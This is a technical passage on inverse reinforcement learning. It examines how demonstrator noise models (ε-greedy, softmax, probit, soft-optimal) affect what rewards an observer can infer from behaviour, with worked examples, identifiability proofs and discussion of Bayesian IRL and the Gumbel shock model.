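Some kinds of noise add no information about the size of value gaps. An ε-greedy demonstrator takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε, splitting ties evenly, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all actions. With two actions and ε = 0.2, it takes the worse one 10 per cent of the time, whether the gap is 0.01 or 1,000. An observer who mistook it for a softmax demonstrator with β = 1 would infer a gap of 2.20 in every state without a tie.

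The ε-greedy policy depends only on which actions the reward makes optimal in each state. The observer can recover the set of optimal actions in each state from the policy, since they are the most probable. The invariance partition is therefore the same as for a maximally supportive optimal demonstrator, with 27 cells for three states and two actions.

Random errors help an observer who sees only recorded runs. In the two-branch example with ε = 0.2, an ε-greedy demonstrator starting at S goes to X in 10 per cent of runs and chooses evenly between the actions there. The observer learns that these actions tie, which an optimal demonstrator starting at S would never show, but this information is still only ordinal.

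The difference between ε-greedy and softmax choice is easier to see with three actions. At ε = 0.3, an ε-greedy demonstrator takes the best action 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time, even if one is nearly as good as the best and the other is disastrous. If the best action is removed, the demonstrator takes the second-best 85 per cent of the time and the worst 15 per cent, so the odds between them rise from 1 to almost 6, although neither action has changed. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) uses this change in odds to distinguish ε-greedy from softmax choice, where removing an action leaves the odds between the others unchanged.

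People's errors do seem to depend on the value gap. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) describe a large body of evidence that people choose correctly more often when the options differ more, for instance when they judge which of two sounds is louder. In a 1951 experiment with bets, Mosteller and Nogee estimated utilities from the bets that people accepted about half the time. In the rest of their data, people did not always choose the option with the higher utility, but they chose it more often as the difference in utility grew. These results support a rule in which errors become rarer as the gap grows, but softmax is only one of many such rules.

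### The same frequencies under another noise law

Such rules can arise when the demonstrator adds a random error to each action's value and takes the action with the highest total. For a choice between two actions, only the difference between the errors matters, and its distribution is the noise law. The softmax rule follows if this difference has a logistic distribution, while a normal distribution gives the probit model, which is also common in economics.

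The table compares the value gaps an observer would infer from the same choice frequencies under four noise laws. The overall scale is arbitrary, so each column is in units of the gap inferred from a 60/40 split.

| Frequency of the better action | Softmax | Probit | Uniform noise | Cauchy noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 11.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 98 |
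| 99.9% | 17.0 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 980 |

Softmax and probit give nearly the same value gap for the 90/10 split, but their estimates differ more as errors become rarer. Under Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values fairly often, the gap for a demonstrator that errs once in a thousand choices is more than 50 times the gap under softmax.

The gaps come in the same order in every column. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out, an observer who knows only that a single noise law governs all the choices can still rank options from their choice frequencies. With an optimal demonstrator, the observer can't even rank the gaps. However, the sizes inferred for the gaps depend on the assumed noise law. A sceptic can therefore object that softmax behaviour looks so informative largely because the observer has assumed so much about it.

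The objection is stronger if the noise varies from one choice to another. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, recall an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which people choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. They choose less randomly here than between Paris and Rome, because the comparison is easier. An observer who assumed the same softmax for both choices would infer a large difference in value between the two Paris trips, although the difference is exactly one dollar. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point about corrections to a text. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version, whether the correction removes a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so a softmax observer would treat the two corrections as equally important.

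An observer cannot tell from choice frequencies which of two options a person prefers if the noise only has to average zero and can differ for each pair of options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues restate this known result and give an example. Someone whose taste for risk fluctuates chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. This person takes the certain payment 60 per cent of the time, but its advantage in utility is never more than 0.83, while the lottery's advantage can reach 2.31. On average, the lottery's utility is higher by about 0.05. An observer who assumed symmetric noise, as in the softmax and probit models, would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the certain payment.

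### Evidence about the noise law

Observers can test a noise law if they can vary the options. Suppose someone picks a over b 90 per cent of the time and b over c 90 per cent of the time. The value gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so this person would pick a over c 98.8 per cent of the time under softmax, 99.5 per cent under probit and 94.9 per cent under Cauchy noise. If the first two frequencies were 60 per cent, softmax and probit would predict 69.2 and 69.4 per cent, and it would take a huge sample to tell them apart.

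Pitis derives softmax choice from a related argument. Pitis assumes that better actions are always more probable, and that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values. The odds of a against c are the odds of a against b multiplied by the odds of b against c, while the value gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. Only an exponential function turns sums into products, so with three or more actions the rule must be softmax. With two actions this constraint doesn't arise, and any increasing function of the gap will do.

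People can violate the condition on odds. In a classic example, a commuter values walking and taking the bus equally and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half of its blue buses red. The commuter, who doesn't care about colour, still walks half the time and now takes each colour of bus a quarter of the time. An observer who treats the colours as separate actions and assumes softmax with β = 1 would infer that walking is better than either bus by log 2, or about 0.69.

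An observer who watches one fixed environment can't run these tests, because each state always offers the same actions. Any policy that gives every action positive probability fits a softmax with suitable value gaps, so the policy alone can't be evidence against the assumption.

The best reply to the objection uses a different kind of data. People tend to decide faster when the options differ more, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger momentary difference in utility produces a faster choice. Let p be the proportion of trials in which a person chooses x over y, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the proportions of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. They proved that if

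p Fx(t) ≥ (1 − p) Fy(t) for every t,

then x has at least as high an average utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise. The condition requires x choices to be at least as common as y choices among the fast decisions, however one defines "fast". It excludes cases in which y wins less often but by a wide margin, since those wins would be quick. In the lottery example, the person takes the certain payment more often, but the very fastest decisions all favour the lottery. The condition therefore fails in both directions, and the observer draws no conclusion instead of a wrong one.

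This answers the objection for ordinal information but only partly for cardinal information. Benkert and colleagues showed that an observer who knew exactly how utility differences translate into decision times could recover the whole distribution of those differences. An observer who knows only that larger differences produce faster decisions can detect only properties that stay the same however the utility scale is stretched, and the size of a gap is not one of them. Response times can also mislead in the same way as frequencies. People quickly choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip without the dollar because the choice is easy, even though the difference in value is small.

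Recent work with human data supports the use of response times, within these limits. Benkert and colleagues used response times to predict, from choices distorted by how the options were presented, what people would choose under neutral conditions. The predictions closely matched choices in the experiment's neutral condition. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times made predictions more accurate in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, and affected the estimates of economically important parameters.

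Whitfill and Slocum compared value gaps inferred from choices with gaps that people stated directly. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses and said how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a 56 per cent smaller squared error than a model trained on binary choices under the Bradley–Terry rule, which is softmax for two options. The first model had an advantage, because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry rule fails because the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but the rule assumes that distribution for the noise around a given gap, not for the gaps across pairs.

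Researchers can also try to make people's choices fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes in a driving game with known rewards. Two of the models they tested apply a softmax, one to the reward collected along the route and the other to how far the driver's decisions fell short of optimal. When the researchers displayed one of these quantities, the corresponding model predicted people's choices better, and learning from those choices generally produced better reward functions. Teaching people to calculate the quantity also made their choices fit better, but it improved the learned rewards only for the model based on suboptimal decisions. These experiments changed what people compared, so they don't show whether the remaining noise is logistic.

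Learning methods can also avoid assuming a noise law. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) relies only on which of two options people tend to prefer, which is much easier to determine than a numerical reward when the law is unknown. Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that assuming the wrong law can bias the inferred rewards, and gives a method that learns a policy directly without knowing the law.

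### When even the direction is an assumption

All of these approaches assume that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner (their term for a demonstrator model). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. A planner that tries to maximise a reward also behaves the same as one that tries to minimise the negative of that reward. Response times can't distinguish these two, since they depend on the size of the difference in value between options, not its sign.

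Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer infer the reward function. A reward function and its opposite are about equally complex, and some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as a person with no preferences whose planner just lists their actions. A realistic account of human biases is much more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that don't come from observation, about what counts as reasonable behaviour. The log-odds identity relies on such an assumption, as does any inference from optimal behaviour.

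### Irrational demonstrators, modelled correctly and incorrectly

Chan and colleagues used simulations to test how much reward inference depends on having the right demonstrator model. They generated 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the demonstrator one of 64 possible reward functions. They simulated a rational demonstrator and eight irrational ones, varying the strength of each irrationality. One was a version of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator that expects its own later mistakes. Others were short-sighted, too optimistic about good outcomes or more sensitive to losses than to gains. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour, knew the demonstrator model and calculated the exact probability of each reward function.

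Seven of the eight types of irrational demonstrator were more informative than the rational one at some strength of irrationality. The exception was the type that weighed gains and losses differently. With 30 steps, an optimistic demonstrator was the most informative, and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10 came third. These comparisons used each type's best setting, and many other settings made inference worse, so the results show that irrationality can help, not that it usually does.

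Most of these demonstrators choose without noise. The optimistic one maximises the wrong quantity, but its choices change with the reward in situations where a rational demonstrator's do not. Systematic bias, like softmax noise, can therefore make behaviour vary with the reward.

A simulated driving task shows the same effect. A car had to merge into another lane, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. Guessing at random gives a log loss of 1.386, where lower is better. A driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four weights, and watching it reduced the loss by only 0.004. A driver that planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough, and watching it reduced the loss by 0.696, about half the maximum.

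When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 but the demonstrator had some other bias, inference was so poor that the learner could do better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior beliefs. A wrong model can have this effect because it makes the learner confident in the wrong reward. With 64 equally likely rewards, the prior has a log loss of 4.16, but a learner that gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.91. In one case, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a small nearby reward instead of a larger, more distant one. The learner inferred from this that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the other.

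A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that small, adversarially chosen errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found that, under reasonable assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

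## Recovering the reward from Boltzmann choices over ordinary optimal action values

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator follows the policy

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in s. An optimal demonstrator with the same reward function would have the same Q*, which assumes that the agent takes the best action at every later step. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator often takes a worse one. In the two-branch example with β = 1, it values state Y at 0.5, the reward for the better action there. But it takes the worse action on 7.6 per cent of its visits to Y, so its average reward there is only 0.31. It chooses at S as if it would never make those mistakes.

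This is a slightly odd way to plan, but it simplifies inference. Q* does not depend on β, so a noisier demonstrator with the same reward has the same action values and follows them less consistently. Doubling β doubles the log-odds between any two actions in every state. The observer can therefore infer the value gaps in one state without considering how noisy the demonstrator will be in later ones.

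Skalse and colleagues list a maximum-entropy method from Ziebart and others (2008) among the methods that assume this model. However, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes that method as giving each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return, which is a different rule. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a method that assumes this model, because it applies the softmax directly to Q*.

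### From choice frequencies to rewards

Suppose the observer knows the whole policy, β, γ and the transition probabilities. The log-odds between two actions, divided by β, give the gap between their values. The most frequent action in a state is optimal, so its advantage is zero, and comparing any action a with it gives the advantage of a:

A*(s,a) = (1/β) [ log π(a|s) − log max π(b|s) ],

with the maximum taken over b. If several actions tie for most frequent, they all give the same answer.

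The advantages show how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state, but not how good the state itself is. The Bellman equation supplies the missing terms. Since Q*(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V*(s), it becomes

r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V*(s) − γ E[V*(s')].

The policy does not reveal V*, but the observer can replace it with any function V that assigns a number to each state:

r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

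We can check that this reward produces the observed policy by substituting Q(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V(s) into its Bellman equation. The largest advantage in every state is zero, so the maximum of Q over actions is V(s). The right-hand side is then r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], which equals A*(s,a) + V(s) = Q(s,a). The equation has only one solution, so Q is the optimal action value for this reward. A softmax over Q gives the observed policy, because V(s) is the same for every action in s and cancels.

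The formula for rewards that explain optimal behaviour had the same form, but it let the observer choose both a value function and the size of the penalty for each suboptimal action. With Boltzmann choices, the policy fixes every penalty at −A*(s,a), so the observer can choose only the value function.

Only the last step, which turns advantages into rewards, uses the discount factor and the transition probabilities. An observer who does not know the transition probabilities can still recover every advantage from the policy and β, but not the rewards.

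With a finite record, the observer has to estimate the policy from observed frequencies. After 100 visits to S in the two-branch example, the estimated value gap has a standard error of about 0.2, while the true gap is only 0.45. Rare actions cause a worse problem, because an action that has not appeared yet has an estimated probability of zero, and the formula gives it an advantage of minus infinity. After 20 visits to Y, there is still about a one-in-five chance that the worse action has not appeared.

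### Which rewards share a policy

Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. Both changes preserve the policy, because redistribution does not change Q* and shaping shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount.

The other half of the proof shows that no further change preserves it. Suppose R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy. The formula for the advantages uses only the policy and β, so both rewards have the same A*. If V₁ and V₂ are their optimal value functions, then

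r₁(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V₁(s) − γ E[V₁(s')],

r₂(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V₂(s) − γ E[V₂(s')].

Let Φ = V₁ − V₂. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Shaping R₁ by Φ therefore gives a reward function with the same expected rewards as R₂. Any remaining difference between these two reward functions has mean zero over the next states, so it is a successor-state redistribution. Φ is zero in terminal states because both value functions are zero there.

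Skalse and Abate give a similar proof that shows why the zero point matters. If two rewards produce the same softmax policy, their advantages can differ only by a constant B(s) in each state. The largest advantage in each state is zero under both rewards, so B(s) must be zero.

Fewer rewards fit the policy if the reward can depend only on the state, as Ramachandran and Amir assume. In the two-room example, the agent chooses at each step which room to be in next. The value gap between going right and going left is γ(R(right) − R(left)), whichever room the agent is in. If it goes right 90 per cent of the time, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the gap is 2.20 and the reward in the right-hand room is higher by 2.44 per step. The policy therefore determines the two rewards up to a shared constant, whereas optimal behaviour only narrowed them to half the plane of possible rewards.

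The observer can also test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. No such reward would fit an agent that went right 90 per cent of the time from one room and 60 per cent from the other, but a reward that depends on the action could.

### The two-branch example

The table gives the demonstrator's full policy at β = 1, the advantages the observer recovers from it, and three reward functions that produce it.

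| State and action | Probability | Advantage | Original reward | Advantages as rewards | Payment for the trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a at S (leads to X) | 0.389 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| b at S (leads to Y) | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.95 |
| either action at X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| better action at Y | 0.924 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| worse action at Y | 0.076 | −2.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −7.5 |

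For instance, the advantage of a at S is log 0.389 − log 0.611, which is −0.45. To get the rewards, the observer chooses values for S, X and Y, while the absorbing state keeps its value of zero. The formula then gives

- r(S,a) = −0.45 + V(S) − 0.9 V(X)
- r(S,b) = V(S) − 0.9 V(Y)
- V(X) for either action at X
- V(Y) for the better action at Y and V(Y) − 2.5 for the worse one.

Setting (V(S), V(X), V(Y)) to (0.45, 0, 0.5) returns the original reward. Setting all three to zero makes the rewards equal to the advantages, so the agent gets a negative reward for any suboptimal action and zero for an optimal one. The last column uses (9.45, 10, −5), which makes X a good state to be in and Y a bad one. The agent still goes to Y, mainly because moving there earns a reward of 13.95.

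The observer still cannot tell whether the agent likes Y, but can rule out the reward of 100 that was consistent with an optimal demonstrator. If X is worth 10, the better action at Y is worth −5 and the trip to X has zero reward, then the trip to Y must have a reward of exactly 13.95. The difference in value between the actions at Y must be 2.5 under every reward function that fits.

### Constant rewards make a prediction

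If every step has the same reward and the process never ends, all actions are equally good and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses uniformly at random. A constant reward therefore cannot explain a demonstrator that prefers one action to another.

Other rewards also predict uniform choice. By the theorem, they are exactly the ones that the observer can build from zero reward by shaping and redistribution. In the two-branch example, if X has a reward of 10, the trip there has a reward of −9, and all other rewards are zero, the demonstrator has no preference at S. An observer who sees uniform choice therefore can't conclude that every individual reward is the same.

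The larger the value gap at a state, the fewer choices it takes to distinguish the original reward from a constant one. In the two-branch example, it takes on average about 190 choices at S to make the record 100 times more probable under the original reward than under a constant one. At Y, where the gap is larger, it takes about 11.

### A softmax over another policy's advantages

Skalse and colleagues derived their theorem from a more general lemma about demonstrators that apply a softmax to the advantages of any fixed base policy π₀. The advantage A^π₀(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following π₀, minus the return from following π₀ from s. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is the case in which π₀ is optimal.

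For other base policies, some advantages can be positive, because taking a different action might improve on π₀. The most frequent action therefore no longer marks the zero point. But the average advantage in a state, weighted by the probabilities in π₀, is always zero, since it compares π₀ with itself. The log-probabilities equal β times the advantages plus a number that is the same for every action in the state. Subtracting their average under π₀ removes that number and gives

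A^π₀(s,a) = (1/β) [ log π(a|s) − Σ π₀(b|s) log π(b|s) ],

with the sum running over b. The observer can then add V(s) − γ E[V(s')] to get the rewards, just as before, and the same proof shows that only shaping and redistribution remain free.

For example, suppose a demonstrator in the two-branch problem expects to choose uniformly at random after its current action. It values Y at −0.75, the average of 0.5 and −2, and X at 0. With β = 1 and the original reward, it goes to Y only 34 per cent of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes there 61 per cent of the time. At Y, the log-odds between its two actions are still 2.5. An observer who knows the base policy is uniform knows the two advantages average to zero, so they must be 1.25 and −1.25.

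The lemma requires the observer to know π₀. An optimal policy depends on the unknown reward, so the observer doesn't know one in advance, but can construct one by taking, in each state, an action the demonstrator chooses most often. The average then puts all its weight on that action, and the formula becomes the one for A*.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

To update their prior over reward functions, Ramachandran and Amir need the likelihood of a record of states and actions. They assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time, so its choices are independent once the reward and the states are given. With the normalising factors written out, the likelihood of the record under a candidate reward R is

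Π exp(β Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ exp(β Q*(sᵢ,b)),

where the product runs over the observed choices and the sum over the actions available in each state. To compute it, an algorithm first solves the decision problem for R, which gives Q*. It then calculates the probability of each observed choice and multiplies these probabilities together. The transition probabilities are the same under every candidate, so they cancel. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior probability of R, and normalising over all candidates, gives the posterior probability.

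Suppose the record consists of five runs through the two-branch example. Three go to Y and take the better action, and two go to X, where the agent takes one action or the other. With β = 1, the likelihood under the original reward is

0.611³ × 0.924³ × 0.389² × 0.5² ≈ 0.0068.

Under a constant reward, each of the ten choices has probability one half, so the likelihood is about 0.0010. The five runs therefore multiply the odds of the original reward against the constant one by about 7. The reward that assigns 100 to the trip to Y has a far lower likelihood, because it gives each trip to X a probability of about 3 in 10³⁸.

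Two rewards in the same cell have the same likelihood for every possible record, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds however much data the observer collects. Data can shift probability between cells, but only the prior determines how probability is distributed within a cell.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior for problems where most states have negligible rewards, and a beta prior for planning problems where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, and it gave more accurate results than priors in which the states are independent.

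Their own formula for the likelihood divides the whole product by a single constant Z, which they treat as cancelling when a sampler compares two rewards. But the softmax denominators depend on the reward and do not cancel. Suppose someone chooses tea once, and β = 1. Without the denominators, values of 5 for tea and 4 for coffee make this choice 20 times as likely as values of 2 and 1, although both pairs predict tea 73 per cent of the time. A large enough constant reward could even have a higher likelihood than the true reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes out the denominators, as do Bajgar, Abate and colleagues.

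A related problem affects Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler converges in polynomial time. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with smaller rewards and the same β chooses more randomly, so β would have to grow with N to describe the same behaviour, and the proof does not cover that case. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the restriction hardly matters because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy, but it does change how randomly a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses.

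Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of demonstrator. One learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other maximised its reward over a limited number of steps. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones and learned better-performing policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither demonstrator followed the softmax rule, so the experiments show that the method can be useful when its model is only roughly right, but they do not test the inversion formula.

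### Working with action values instead of rewards

Finding Q* for each candidate reward takes the most computation. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a sampler that solves the decision problem again for every candidate. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by storing the current optimal policy. While that policy stays optimal, the action values are a linear function of the rewards. When it stops being optimal, a few steps of policy improvement usually find the new optimal policy.

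Bajgar and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called ValueWalk, which proposes action values and calculates the rewards from them:

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ].

Computing the rewards from the action values takes one step, because the maximum is easy to find once the action values are given. This is the same step that turned advantages into rewards above, except that the advantages and the value function are already added together. The method calculates the likelihood from the action values and the prior probability from the rewards. It also includes a correction factor, because equal volumes in the space of action values can correspond to unequal volumes in the space of rewards.

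Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to larger problems. They approximate the posterior over action values by a Gaussian distribution and derive the distribution over rewards from it. Adding the same number to all the action values in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a record can determine the gaps between action values precisely while leaving the values themselves uncertain. Their method therefore has to represent the correlations between the values as well as the uncertainty in each. It is the first Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning to train directly on raw pixels, and they tested it on tasks including two Atari games.

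## Recovering the reward from soft-optimal choices

A soft-optimal demonstrator applies a softmax to action values, as a Boltzmann-rational one does, but it calculates those values expecting to keep choosing at random later, and it counts that randomness as a benefit. In the two-branch example, this changes which action it prefers at S.

### One choice with an entropy bonus

Suppose an agent faces a single decision in which action a is worth x(a). It chooses a probability q(a) for each action so as to maximise

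Σ q(a) x(a) + (1/β) H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a).

The first term favours putting all the probability on the best action, and the second favours spreading it evenly. To find the best compromise, let p be the softmax of the values and let L be their log-sum-exp:

p(a) = exp(β x(a)) / Σ exp(β x(b)),

L = (1/β) log Σ exp(β x(b)).

Taking the logarithm of p(a) and rearranging gives x(a) = L + (1/β) log p(a). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

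L − (1/β) Σ q(a) log( q(a)/p(a) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best by following the softmax, which achieves a total of L.

At Y in the two-branch example, the actions are worth 0.5 and −2. With β = 1, the softmax gives the better one a probability of 92.4 per cent. The agent's average reward is then 0.310 and its entropy is 0.269, for a total of 0.579. Always taking the better action would give a total of only 0.5.

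### The soft Bellman equation

In a longer problem, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Let Vsoft(s) be the largest total of reward and entropy bonus the agent can expect from state s onwards, so that

Qsoft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Vsoft(s')].

The decision in s is now a single choice between actions worth Qsoft(s,a), so the result above applies:

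Vsoft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Qsoft(s,a)),

π(a|s) = exp( β (Qsoft(s,a) − Vsoft(s)) ).

Putting the formula for Vsoft into the one for Qsoft gives the soft Bellman equation.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this equation has exactly one solution. If no action value changes by more than Δ, no exponential exp(βQ) changes by more than a factor of exp(βΔ), and neither does their sum. The log-sum-exp therefore changes by at most Δ, just as a maximum would, so the argument for the ordinary Bellman equation also applies here. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds of substitution reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its original size.

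Each reward function therefore has exactly one soft-optimal policy. The observer needs no tie-breaking rule, because actions with equal soft values get equal probabilities.

### Keeping options open

In the two-branch example with β = 1, both actions at X are worth 0, so Vsoft(X) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, while Vsoft(Y) = 0.579. Discounting gives Qsoft(S,a) = 0.624 and Qsoft(S,b) = 0.521. The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator therefore goes to Y with probability 1/(1 + e^0.103) ≈ 0.474, compared with 0.61 for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and 1 for an optimal one.

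The soft-optimal demonstrator earns an average reward of 0.31 at Y and nothing at X. But the two actions at X are equally good, so it chooses between them at random, which gives it 0.42 more entropy than at Y. A demonstrator that expected its later choices to be noisy but placed no value on that noise would prefer Y.

These figures assume that the absorbing state has only one action and so adds no entropy. If it had two, the demonstrator would receive a bonus of log 2 at every later step, making the absorbing state worth 6.93. Its choices would not change, because it reaches that state equally fast through X and Y.

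The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator prefers X only when its choices are noisy enough. The entropy bonus shrinks as β grows, and above β ≈ 1.31 the demonstrator goes to Y more often than to X. At β = 2, it goes to Y 57 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's preference never reverses as β changes, because Q* does not depend on β.

Entropy can create preferences even when all rewards are zero. Suppose an agent in this setting stands at a junction between two rooms. The left room has one exit, the right room has ten, and every exit leads back to the junction. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator assigns every action a value of zero, so it goes left and right equally often. A soft-optimal demonstrator values the right room more by (1/β) log 10, the bonus for choosing evenly among ten exits. Discounted by γ, this bonus makes the odds of going right 10^γ to 1. At γ = 0.9, the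 odds are about 7.9 to 1, so the demonstrator goes right in 89 per cent of rounds.

β does not appear in these odds. A larger β makes the bonus smaller, but it makes the demonstrator respond to differences in value more sharply in the same proportion. When all rewards are zero, the drift towards states with more actions is therefore equally strong at every level of noise.

The drift also makes predictions depend on how the observer lists the actions. If the ten exits differ only in colour, the observer could reasonably list them as a single action, and would then predict an even split at the junction. In the repainted-bus example, splitting one action into two changed the odds when choosing between them. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, it also changes earlier choices. Subtracting (1/β) log m from the bonus in a state with m actions removes the drift, because the bonus then measures randomness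 relative to uniform choice. But this changes the demonstrator model, so the observer would infer different rewards from the same behaviour.

### The same choices without a taste for randomness

Economists arrived at the same equations without assuming that people value randomness for its own sake. In 1987 John Rust modelled the decision of when to replace a bus engine as a dynamic discrete choice, in which the decision-maker has information that the researcher lacks. An agent that takes action a in state s receives r(s,a) + ε(a), where the shock ε(a) stands for everything that affects the action's appeal at the time but does not appear in the data. The agent sees the current shocks before it chooses, and takes the action with the highest total value. It knows only the distribution of future shocks.

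Kang proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks are independent, average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel variable with location ν and scale 1 is below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−ν))). To find the distribution of the largest of several such variables, multiply the probabilities that each one is below x:

exp(−e^(−x) Σ e^νᵢ).

This is again a Gumbel distribution, with location log Σ e^νᵢ. If we add a shock to each action's value, the highest resulting value therefore has an average equal to the log-sum-exp of the original action values. The probability that a given action has the highest value is its softmax probability. These are the formulas for Vsoft and π at β = 1, and shocks with scale 1/β give the formulas for other values of β. The same reward function produces the same policy in both models, so we cannot distinguish the models from any record of states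 and actions.

The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the shock model. The agent sees the shocks before it chooses, so it tends to pick an action with a favourable one. Kang calculates that, at β = 1, the shock of a chosen action averages −log π(a|s), and averaging this over the actions gives the entropy. At Y, for example, the agent takes the worse action only when that action's shock is at least 2.5 higher than the other's. This happens 7.6 per cent of the time, and the worse action's shock then averages 2.58.

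In the shock model, the agent's choices are not random from its own point of view. It takes the action with the lower average reward at Y only when the shocks make that action better that day. The model also helps explain the preference for X, since two options with equal average rewards are worth more than either alone when the agent can see which is better before choosing. The inferred r(s,a) is the average payoff of an action and leaves out the shocks.

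Suppose a helper offers to take over at Y and always choose the action with a reward of 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose deviations are mistakes, would gain, because it averages only 0.31 on its own. An agent with private shocks would lose, because choosing for itself at Y is worth 0.579. The helper cannot see the shocks, so it would override the agent even when they made the other action better. An agent that values entropy would lose the same amount, because the helper would remove the randomness it values.

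The shock model also affects how to list the ten exits, because the agent benefits from having ten only if each has its own independent shock. Independent shocks are plausible if the exits lead through different streets, but not if they differ only in colour.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy gives

(1/β) log π(a|s) = Qsoft(s,a) − Vsoft(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the action. The log-probability gives it directly here, whereas with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator the observer had to compare each action with the most frequent one to find the zero point. The soft advantage is negative for every action, including the best, unless the state offers only one, because an agent that committed to its best action would lose the entropy bonus for that step.

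Since r(s,a) = Qsoft(s,a) − γ E[Vsoft(s')], the observer can write

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + Vsoft(s) − γ E[Vsoft(s')].

The policy does not reveal Vsoft. Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can put any function V in its place:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

To check this, let Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s). The log-sum-exp of Q over the actions in s is V(s) + (1/β) log Σ π(a|s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. Q therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and its softmax is the observed policy.

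The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward (1/β) log π(a|s). The logarithm of the policy, scaled by 1/β, is therefore a reward function that explains the policy. Under this reward, the average reward in each state is −1/β times the policy's entropy there, which the entropy bonus cancels exactly, so every state has value zero. The agent has no reason to prefer one future state to another and could behave the same way without looking ahead.

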